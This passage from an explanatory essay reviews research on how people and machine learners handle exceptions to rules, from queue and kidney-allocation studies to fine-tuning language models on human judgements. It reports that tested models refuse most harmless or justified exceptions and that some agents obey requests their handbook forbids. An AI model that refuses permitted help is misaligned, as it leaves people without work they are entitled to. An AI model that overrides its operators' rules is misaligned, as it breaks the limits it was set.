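| Outside the wording | A low-flying drone | A pushchair |

Struchiner, Hannikainen and de Almeida (2020), in *An Experimental Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, gave people stories that separately varied whether someone had violated a rule's wording and whether they had violated its purpose, then asked whether that person had broken the rule. Both affected the answers, and wording had the larger effect overall. When the conditions encouraged analysis rather than spontaneous answers, people gave more weight to wording and less to purpose. Hannikainen and colleagues (2022), in *Coordination and Expertise Foster Legal Textualism*,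 also found that people across 15 countries relied mainly on wording, though how much they did so varied widely between countries. Legal experts relied on it more than other people did.

Participants in these experiments judged whether someone broke a rule, while those in the queue studies judged whether breaking it was acceptable. One person may think that an ambulance driver breaks the rule about vehicles but is right to do so, while another thinks that the rule never applied to ambulances. Both treat the ambulance as an exception, which is what matters to a learner, but a dataset of answers to "did the driver break the rule?" would record their opinions as opposites.

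Jin and colleagues invented a rule and stated its purpose in a story. A summer camp bans "cannonballing", which means jumping into the pool with one's knees tucked up. In one version, the camp made the rule because splashes were ruining the children's art. A small girl jumps quietly but makes a big splash, and 32% of people allowed it. In another version, the camp wants to protect the art class from noise, and a girl has to jump in quickly because a bee is attacking her. About 70% allowed that. People could not have memorised exceptions to an invented rule, so they must have worked them out from the circumstances. But they disagreed considerably about an apparently easy case, since almost a third excused the girl who splashed, even though she defeated the rule's purpose and had no special reason to break it.

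### Asking the same person again

To find out whether people are inconsistent, researchers have to ask the same person the same question more than once, because people who disagree with each other, like the restaurant customers choosing between chicken and steak, may each be consistent. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) did this in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asking participants in up to ten sessions over two weeks which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. In the larger of two studies, the patients differed in features such as the years of life they would gain, their time on the waiting list and the number of elderly people who depended on them. Each session had 60 pairs of patients. Six of the pairs came up twice in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of the features rearranged to make the repetition harder to notice.

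For each pair, the researchers measured stability as the share of a person's answers that matched her more frequent answer. The figures come from the 52 people who answered at least half the questions.

| Pair | Share of all answers for the more popular patient | Average stability within a person |
|---|---|---|
| Easy 1 | 99.2% | 99.0% |
| Easy 2 | 99.7% | 99.6% |
| Easy 3 | 99.5% | 99.4% |
| Controversial 1 | 63.2% | 85.8% |
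| Controversial 2 | 52.9% | 86.4% |
| Controversial 3 | 71.9% | 87.9% |

On the second controversial pair, the group split almost evenly, but each person gave their usual answer about 86% of the time. Someone who tossed a coin for all 20 answers would give their more frequent answer about 59% of the time. Most of the disagreement was therefore between people with fairly settled views.

Of the 52 people, 47 changed their answer to at least one repeated pair. They took longer over the answers that departed from their usual choice, so they were not simply rushing. Participants could correct a choice before confirming it but did so in less than 2% of cases, so few of the changes can have been slips that they noticed. People changed their answers most when the two patients were nearly equal by their own standards, as the Boltzmann model predicts, although Boerstler and colleagues estimated those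 standards partly from the same answers.

The researchers also trained a separate model on each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. Two models of the same person agreed on 79.6% of pairs on average, while models of different people agreed on 73.4%. Only part of the disagreement between models of the same person comes from people being inconsistent. Even when the researchers generated the answers from a fixed rule, models trained on them agreed on only 88.6% of pairs, because 60 answers are not enough to determine the rule. People's inconsistency accounts for roughly the remaining 9 percentage points of disagreement.

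Studies of sacrificial dilemmas, in which someone can save several people by letting or making others die, give similar results. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2023) found that between 8% and 20% of participants reversed their judgement when they faced the same dilemma again.

### The limit on any learner's accuracy

Suppose a person gives her usual answer with probability s each time, independently of what she said before. Even a learner that knows her usual answer can then predict her next one correctly only a fraction s of the time. Two of her answers differ when she gives the usual one once and the other one once, in either order, so

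chance that her answer changes = 2s(1 − s)

This converts the share of people who change their answers into a limit on accuracy. If everyone is equally changeable, a share of 8% gives s ≈ 96%, and a share of 20% gives s ≈ 89%. But the changes may all come from some people who answer at random, while everyone else never changes. On any repetition, half of the people answering at random will change their answer, so a share of 20% means that 40% of people answer at random. A learner can then predict half of the random answers and all of the others, for an accuracy of 80%. For a share of 8%, the same calculation gives 92%. The limit for sacrificial dilemmas therefore lies between 80% and 96%, depending on the dilemma and on how the changes are spread across people.

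For the kidney decisions, the limit on a model's accuracy is about 99% on easy pairs and at most 86 to 88% on controversial ones. Awad and colleagues asked each person about each queue only once, so the limit for their data is unknown. Their best model got 21% of answers wrong, which could be because people wavered, because the model missed stable differences between people, or both.

Repeating a question can help show which answer a person usually gives, even though the limit on predicting her next answer remains. If s is 86%, a single answer differs from her usual one 14% of the time, but the majority of three answers differs from it only about 5% of the time. Boerstler and colleagues recommend repeating questions for this reason when the stakes are high. Repetition works less well when s is close to 50%, and a learner depends heavily on these cases because they show where a person draws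 the line.

An observer can use the same figures to judge whether a departure is noise. Suppose the clerk changes her decisions as often as the kidney participants did. In easy cases she departs from her usual decision about once in a hundred times, so an observer should expect roughly one accidental acceptance among her 80 ordinary late returns. She accepted all fifteen late returns of faulty goods, which is far too many to be accidents. But if she once accepts a late return from a customer who has been in hospital, and that is a hard case for her, there is about a 14% chance that she would usually refuse. From one such return, the observer cannot yet tell whether it is an exception or noise.

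Even genuine wavering may not be a mistake, because a participant who thinks two patients have equal claims can choose one today and the other tomorrow without being inconsistent. Boerstler and colleagues point out that the patients do care about the result, so a system that learned from these choices would still need to distinguish the arbitrary ones from the rest.

### Where the pattern is clear

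Boerstler and colleagues call a case controversial when less than 75% of answers agree. By that standard, 12 of the 25 queue scenarios are uncontroversial, including the diabetic customer, the dropped spoon and the traveller with three hours to spare. One consideration usually outweighs the rest in these scenarios. If the kidney results carry over, people are also very likely to give the same answer if asked again, so a learner could pick up a widely shared pattern. In another seven scenarios, five of them at the airport, the majority is smaller than 60%. In those seven, a learner can at best find out what each person tends to allow. All these answers are about imagined cases in which the respondents have nothing at stake, and people may act differently at a real counter.

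Two of the queue scenarios also resemble the clerk's favouritism. At the deli, 69% of people let a customer join a spouse who was already ordering, but outside the bathroom only 27% let someone join a friend at the front. Given these answers, a learner might infer that friendship is also a poor excuse for a late return. None of these experiments tested whether the exceptions people make to one rule predict those they make to another.

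## Learning exceptions from decisions and from stated reasons

When a shop clerk accepts the return of a torn coat, her decision fits both "accept faulty goods" and "accept goods if the shop was to blame". If she adds that customers shouldn't pay for the shop's mistakes, a learner can guess what she would do about a parcel that the courier lost. Most of the evidence on whether such reasons help a machine learn comes from large language models.

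### Predicting which exceptions people allow

Jin and colleagues' queue and swimming-pool cases come from MoralExceptQA, a set of 148 cases for testing whether a language model can predict when most people would allow someone to break a rule. Of these, 54 concern property, and in them a stranger asks a man called Hank to do something to his neighbour's house without the neighbour's permission. Only 3% of people thought Hank could break all the windows for $100, but 87% thought he could paint over a mural by the neighbour's daughter if the stranger would otherwise kill his son.

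In 61% of the cases, most people kept to the rule, so a program that always answers "no" is right that often. In 2022 InstructGPT, an OpenAI model, was right 64% of the time, and nearly all its mistakes were exceptions that it wrongly refused. Jin and colleagues then made it answer questions about the rule's purpose and about who would gain or lose before it decided. Its accuracy rose only to 66%, but it no longer refused almost everything. Its F1 score, which reflects both wrong refusals and wrong permissions, rose from 54 to 64, compared with 49 for random guessing. On the property cases it still did no better than a program that always answers "no".

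When Jin and colleagues asked InstructGPT to explain its answers, it quoted the rule without mentioning what was unusual about the situation in 79% of cases. Its estimates of how much harm an act would cause were right 54% of the time, compared with 29% for guessing. Its answers about whether an act went against the rule's purpose were about as accurate as guessing.

These scores are four years old and are weak evidence about current models. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey, cites later work in which larger models came close to people's average moral preferences but gave almost the same answer every time on questions that divide people. MoralExceptQA's main score would not show this lack of variation, because it counts only the majority answer.

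### Torn shirts and expensive flour

In *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions*, DiSorbo, Ju and Aral (2026) asked models to make the decision themselves instead of predicting what people would say. They wrote ten scenarios, each with a rule and a reason to break it, and made six graded versions of each. In one, a friend needs flour for a birthday cake and has said not to pay more than $10, but the cheapest bag costs between $10.01 and $25, depending on the version. In another, a shirt company accepts returns only in original condition, but a customer's shirt was already torn when it arrived.

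The researchers recruited 303 people in the United States. Each person answered all ten scenarios at a randomly chosen level, so about 50 people judged each of the 60 cases. They also explained every answer.

| Case | Share who made the exception |
|---|---|
| Buy flour one cent over the limit | 92.3% |
| Run a red light to help someone who has fainted | 83.3% |
| Give food stamps now to a family $1 over the income limit | 79.1% |
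| Accept the return of a shirt that arrived torn | 72.7% |
| Deliver a pizza 0.01 miles outside the delivery area | 59.6% |
| Deliver a pizza 15 miles outside it | 9.4% |

The thirteen models, which OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic released in 2024 and 2025, refused almost everything. OpenAI's models refused significantly more often than people in all 60 cases, and Google's Gemini models, the most flexible group, did so in 48.

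Asking the models to apply an ethical theory made little difference. When told to judge by consequences, OpenAI's GPT-4o refused to buy the flour at $10.01 because the friend might be upset. But the researchers took the first word of each reply as the decision, so GPT-4o's "no" came before any reasoning about consequences. When GPT-4o-mini had to reason first, the average gap between its refusal rate and people's fell only from 45.3 to 40.6 percentage points. *From Literal to Liberal* (2025) proposes a more detailed prompt that sets out how to weigh a rule against its intent.

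DiSorbo and colleagues then trained two models further on people's answers (*fine-tuning*). They trained some versions on only a "yes" or "no", and others on the answer followed by the person's explanation. Each version learned from a single scenario. The figures are average differences between the models' refusal rates and people's, in percentage points.

| Training | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
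|---|---|---|
| None | 42.6 | 37.4 |
| Yes/no answers | 29.3 | 16.2 |
| Answers with explanations | 15.9 | 21.9 |
| Answers with explanations, tested on other scenarios | 23.6 | 15.8 |

The abstract calls explanations "critical". That fits GPT-4o but not Gemini, which did slightly better without them.

The comparison for GPT-4o is uneven because OpenAI's system rejected many of the training sets for apparent breaches of its usage policies. The model learned from 303 bare answers in each of four scenarios, but from only 50 explained answers in each of those four and the flour scenario. Even if the model trained on explanations had matched people perfectly in the flour scenario, its average gap on the other four would be 5 × 15.9 / 4 ≈ 19.9, still well below the 29.3 for bare answers. So the extra scenario cannot account for the whole improvement, which is more impressive because it came from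 fewer examples.

The explanations may still have helped just by adding text. Fifty explained answers, at about 18 words each, contain about 900 words, three times as many as 303 bare answers. Training a model on explanations shuffled between people who gave opposite answers would help show whether the content of the explanations matters.

The Gemini comparison is fairer because both kinds of training used data from all 303 people and all ten scenarios, and it favours yes/no answers without explanations. DiSorbo and colleagues suggest that a larger number of yes/no answers can make up for missing explanations. But GPT-4o learned much less from the same 303 answers per scenario, so quantity alone cannot explain why the two models differed.

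Explanations also can't have worked by making the models reason before answering, because the training examples give "yes" or "no" first and the reason second. Any benefit must come from what the models learned during training.

### Do exceptions to one rule carry over to another?

DiSorbo and colleagues' last test bears on this question, which the queue experiments left open. For example, a model that had learned only about flour had to decide about pizzas, shirts and food stamps. Both models' decisions stayed much closer to people's than they had been before training.

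Oddly, Gemini did better on unfamiliar scenarios than on the ones it had trained on, with a gap of 15.8 points instead of 21.9, possibly because training mainly made it less strict. The untrained models refused nearly everything, so any increase in leniency would bring them closer to people. In the six cases in the table of people's answers, a system that always refuses has an average gap of 66 points, while one that ignores the details of each case and tosses a coin has a gap of 30.

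The researchers checked for this by shuffling the levels, so that they might compare a model's decisions about $25 flour, for instance, with people's decisions about $10.01 flour. The gap between the model's decisions and people's was reliably smaller when the levels matched, so the trained models had learned something about which cases are more serious. The test doesn't show how much of the improvement came from that and how much from leniency.

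It is also unclear whether models transfer better to new rules when trained on stated reasons than when trained on decisions alone. According to the paper's discussion, the Gemini models trained on bare answers also transferred, but the results give transfer figures only for models trained on explanations.

Even a gap of zero would be a strange goal for a shop, because a model that matched people exactly would refuse 27% of torn shirts at random, much like the system that learned how often the clerk made exceptions but not when. The 27% probably comes more from people disagreeing with each other than from individuals wavering, so a shop would have to choose whose view to follow. DiSorbo and colleagues also note that professionals may follow policies more closely than the public does, and that people in other countries may judge differently.

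### Newer models

*On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) found that 19 of 22 models leaned towards following the rule in basic moral scenarios, and that newer releases from most developers leaned that way more strongly. Adding details about consequences, emotions or relationships moved most of the models towards breaking the rule. That shift would help when someone has fainted, but a model that gives weight to relationships might also accept late returns from the clerk's friends.

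In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison and Manuali (2026) asked models to help people get round rules that were unjust, absurd, illegitimate or open to a justified exception. The models refused 75.4% of the time, even when helping would have been harmless. In 57.5% of cases they discussed why the rule might not apply, but they generally declined anyway.

Models can also give up rules too easily. *HANDBOOK.md* (2026) tested whether agents, models that carry out tasks by themselves, followed a long company handbook. A common failure was obeying a plausible request that the handbook prohibited, sometimes after finding and quoting the relevant section. Training that only makes a model more willing to grant exceptions could make this worse.

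Written exceptions are easier in some respects, because the model is given the whole rule. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) found that every leading model tested was right every time on one set of eligibility rules, while the smaller GPT-5-nano was right 48.8% of the time. It also found that leading models can lose track of longer chains of exceptions. None of these tests repeats DiSorbo and colleagues' training experiment on a 2026 model.

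### When experts cannot state their standard

Stated reasons are of limited use if people can't explain their decisions. Researchers at Bridgewater, an investment firm, met this problem when they tried to automate choosing which documents were worth an investor's time. In Thinking Machines' *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks* (June 2026), they write that investors found these decisions trivial but got stuck trying to explain them. For example, the investors judged an article about Donald Trump's claim to Greenland irrelevant and one about his threat of new tariffs on China relevant, though both concern geopolitics and finance.

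Leading models were right about half the time when given a plain description of each of six tasks. The investors then wrote fuller instructions and suggested separating relevant articles that were interesting from those that were not. This raised accuracy to the mid-70s, and the best model with instructions reached 78.2%. A smaller open model, Qwen3-235B, reached 84.7% after training on labelled documents.

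So the investors could state much of their standard, and their labels contained something more. But training on labels did not automatically beat giving instructions. Qwen reached only 73.5% with the first training method, and it overtook the best model with instructions only after the researchers improved the method. Also, three of the six tasks involved separating standard text from new material, which requires less taste than judging what is interesting.

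The labels also call for some caution because they first came from non-experts. The researchers trained a model on these labels and sent the experts only the examples where the model's prediction differed from the training label. This catches careless slips, but if the non-experts always made the same mistake, the model would learn to reproduce it and the experts would never see those examples. The researchers measured final accuracy on a separate test set, against the investors' own judgements.

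Thinking Machines sells Tinker, the training service that the Bridgewater team used, and the article promotes it. An independent test would be more convincing, especially because the published results cover only data that Bridgewater agreed to release.

### Turning choices back into principles

A trained model may apply a standard that nobody can read. Other researchers try to recover the standard as sentences. *Inverse Constitutional AI*, by Arduin Findeis and colleagues, starts with pairs of model outputs and a record of which one people preferred. It works in four steps:

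1. A language model suggests principles that could explain each choice, such as "prefer the shorter answer".
2. The method groups similar suggestions and keeps one from each group.
3. A language model checks which output each principle favours in every pair.
4. The method keeps the principles that agree with people's choices most often.

The result is a short list, and a language model that follows it should reproduce most of the original choices. Applied to the clerk's record, the method might return "accept faulty goods" and "accept goods from friends". A manager can read these sentences and cross them out, as with the logical formulas that Kasenberg and colleagues searched for. Unlike with those formulas, nobody has to list the features in advance, because the language model supplies the vocabulary.

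*What's In My Human Feedback?*, by Rajiv Movva and colleagues, converts the two outputs in each pair into lists of numbers and trains a network to express the differences between them using a few features at a time. A language model then describes each feature in words, and a statistical model estimates which features predict people's choices. The paper found that users of a popular site for comparing chatbots tended to vote against refusals, often in favour of toxic replies. Developers can then decide whether to train on such a pattern.

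This method also distinguishes what people prefer from what a dataset can measure. If no pair of outputs differs in politeness, the choices don't show whether people value it. Likewise, if a record includes no lost parcels, no method can extract a principle about them from it.

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human—AI coordination*, extracted principles from a simple game of crossing a road. One player controls a pedestrian and the other a car, and both adjust their speed. Crossing first earns 50 points, changing speed costs points, and a collision costs the driver 100 and the pedestrian 150. From 3,456 rounds between 96 people, the researchers compared rounds with high and low combined scores and found three principles:

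- The players make it clear early who will go first.
- One player claims priority and the other yields.
- The player with the advantage, through position, speed or a smaller penalty, usually goes first.

When the researchers wrote these principles into the instructions for five language models, the models coordinated better with recorded human players. In live games, a smaller model that had learned from the instructed ones scored nearly four times as much as a baseline strategy and 43% more than pairs of people did.

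Yang and colleagues selected the principles by score, so they describe what works in the game and not necessarily what players think is right. Even from equal starting positions, the car tended to go first, partly because its driver lost fewer points in a crash. Pedestrians may accept this as fair, or they may just be afraid of losing more points. A machine given this pattern as a social norm will predict that pedestrians yield in either case.

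### Robots that ask about what they have missed

Researchers can also ask for more information where the record is unclear. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) gives the example of someone teaching a robot arm to carry coffee across a table. She concentrates on keeping the cup upright, and the arm passes a laptop at varying distances. She may not mind how close the arm gets to the laptop, or she may be too busy with the cup to control the distance.

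Their method is still IRL, with a Boltzmann model of the person, but it allows the person's care to vary between features:

P(movement) ∝ exp(Σ βᵢ θᵢ φᵢ)

Here φᵢ measures a feature, such as distance from the laptop, θᵢ is how much she values it, and βᵢ is how carefully she controlled it. If either θᵢ or βᵢ is zero, the feature drops out of the formula, so we cannot tell from her demonstrations which one was zero. This is the familiar ambiguity between the size of a reward and β, applied to a single feature.

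The robot looks for features that vary more across a person's demonstrations than they would if the person were controlling them. A language model removes those that seem irrelevant to the task. The robot then tells the person, for example, that it is uncertain about how to handle the distance to the laptop, and asks for more demonstrations. The person responds with movements, so the only stated explanation comes from the robot.

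In a study with 12 people and a real robot arm, demonstrations given after such an explanation improved the learned reward by 0.021 on a scale from 0 to 1. Demonstrations without guidance worsened it by 0.018, and those given after watching the robot's current behaviour worsened it by 0.016. But when the robot had named a feature, and only then, the learning method assumed that people had concentrated on it. When Merker and colleagues made the same assumption in all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant. Without the assumption, demonstrations given after an explanation also worsened the reward. Much of the benefit therefore came from this assumption, which the explanation made reasonable.

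*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), by the same team, replaces the extra demonstrations with choices between two movements. The robot keeps what it has learned about well-demonstrated features, discards its guesses about the unclear ones and selects questions about the unclear ones. In simulation, this improved the result by 13% on average after five questions. In a second study with 12 people, telling participants which feature to consider also improved the learned reward and made the questions easier to answer.

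When questions concentrated on one feature, the learned reward in some simulations improved at first and then got worse, because answers about the laptop alone gave no information about how to balance it against keeping the cup upright. One participant wasn't sure how much priority to give the named feature. Exceptions depend on this kind of balance. If a robot asks the clerk to think only about friendship, it may learn that she likes to help friends, but not whether that should outweigh the thirty-day limit.

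In both studies with people, the robot always named the right feature, and the participants already knew what the task required. A clerk with an unstated exception would get less help from the robot, which can ask only about features on its list.

### How these methods differ from IRL

| Method | What the learner produces | Does it model how people choose? | Where the features come from |
|---|---|---|---|
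| Standard IRL | A reward function | Yes | Usually the designer |
| Training on answers or explanations | A policy | No | The language model's earlier training |
| Extracting principles | Sentences | At most a simple statistical model | A language model or researchers |
| Robots that ask | A reward function | Yes, Boltzmann | The designer, with a language model as a filter |

Training a language model on people's answers is imitation. It does not require estimating anyone's discount factor or modelling how they handle temptation, so it avoids errors in those steps. But it also has no way to treat an answer as a mistake. If most people in the training data give in to insistent customers, the model learns to do so too.

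Russell preferred learning rewards to imitating behaviour because a copied policy fails when circumstances change. Language models partly avoid this problem because their training text contains a great deal of information about shirts, friends and birthdays. This information acts as the prior that a learner needs to choose between rules that fit the same record. Because the prior comes from what people have written, it includes their prejudices, and it is harder to inspect than a list of features.

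Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to all of these methods, since it covers stated reasons as well as actions. A finite set of answers still fits many rules and may omit rare cases. Asking people to judge an imagined case removes some causes of error, such as a queue of angry customers, but it records what they think they would do rather than what they do.

### Whether people's reasons are real

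The main objection to learning from explanations is that people may invent them. In a 1977 review, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None mentioned the pair's position, and when asked about it, nearly all denied that it had mattered. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their choices using shared theories about what would be a sensible reason, instead of observing what influenced them.

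Jonathan Haidt and colleagues found something similar in moral judgement. They told people about a brother and sister who had sex once, in secret and with contraception, and suffered no harm. Many participants called it wrong and kept their verdict even after the experimenter had rebutted their reasons one by one and they could not defend it. Haidt called this *moral dumbfounding*. Edward Royzman and colleagues later replied that many participants hadn't believed that the act was harmless. If so, those participants had a reason for their verdict, and the experimenter was wrong to dismiss it.

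DiSorbo and colleagues' participants may also have given incomplete reasons. Several said they accepted the torn shirt because the damage wasn't the customer's fault. That reason applies equally to a shirt that arrived ripped in half, yet people refused to take that shirt back more often than any other. With about 50 people per case, the difference could be chance, but a mismatch like this, if real, would show that the stated reason was incomplete.

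A stated reason can help a learner even if it didn't cause the decision. Suppose the clerk's rule is equally likely to be about faulty goods or about the shop's responsibility. Her fifteen decisions fit both rules, so they leave the odds unchanged. She then says she accepted a coat because the shop was to blame. If she would say this 80% of the time under the second rule and 30% under the first, the odds in favour of the second rise to 0.8/0.3 ≈ 2.7 to 1, a probability of about 73%. Her statement would be uninformative only if she were equally likely to make it under both rules.

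Reasons that people invent from shared theories may be better evidence of a norm than of a motive. To learn a norm, an observer needs to know which justifications a group accepts, and people give those justifications when they have to explain themselves. A clerk who accepts the return of a faulty coat because she wants to go home may still say that customers shouldn't pay for the shop's mistakes. She has then stated the exception correctly, even though it wasn't her motive.

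The same habit makes explanations of violations the least reliable. If the clerk is asked why she accepted a friend's late return, she is unlikely to say it was because he is her friend. She may say it was because he is honest, and believe it. A model that learns from her explanations could then favour her friends and give a respectable reason for it. The model also wouldn't necessarily act on that reason afterwards. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) reports 218 cases in which language-model agents playing poker stated a rule correctly and then misapplied it, almost always by playing too cautiously.

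The observer can check the clerk's explanation against her decisions. If honesty is her reason, she should also accept late goods from strangers she has good grounds to trust. If she turns those strangers away, the observer has evidence that honesty is not her whole reason, which neither her explanation nor her decisions about friends would have shown alone.
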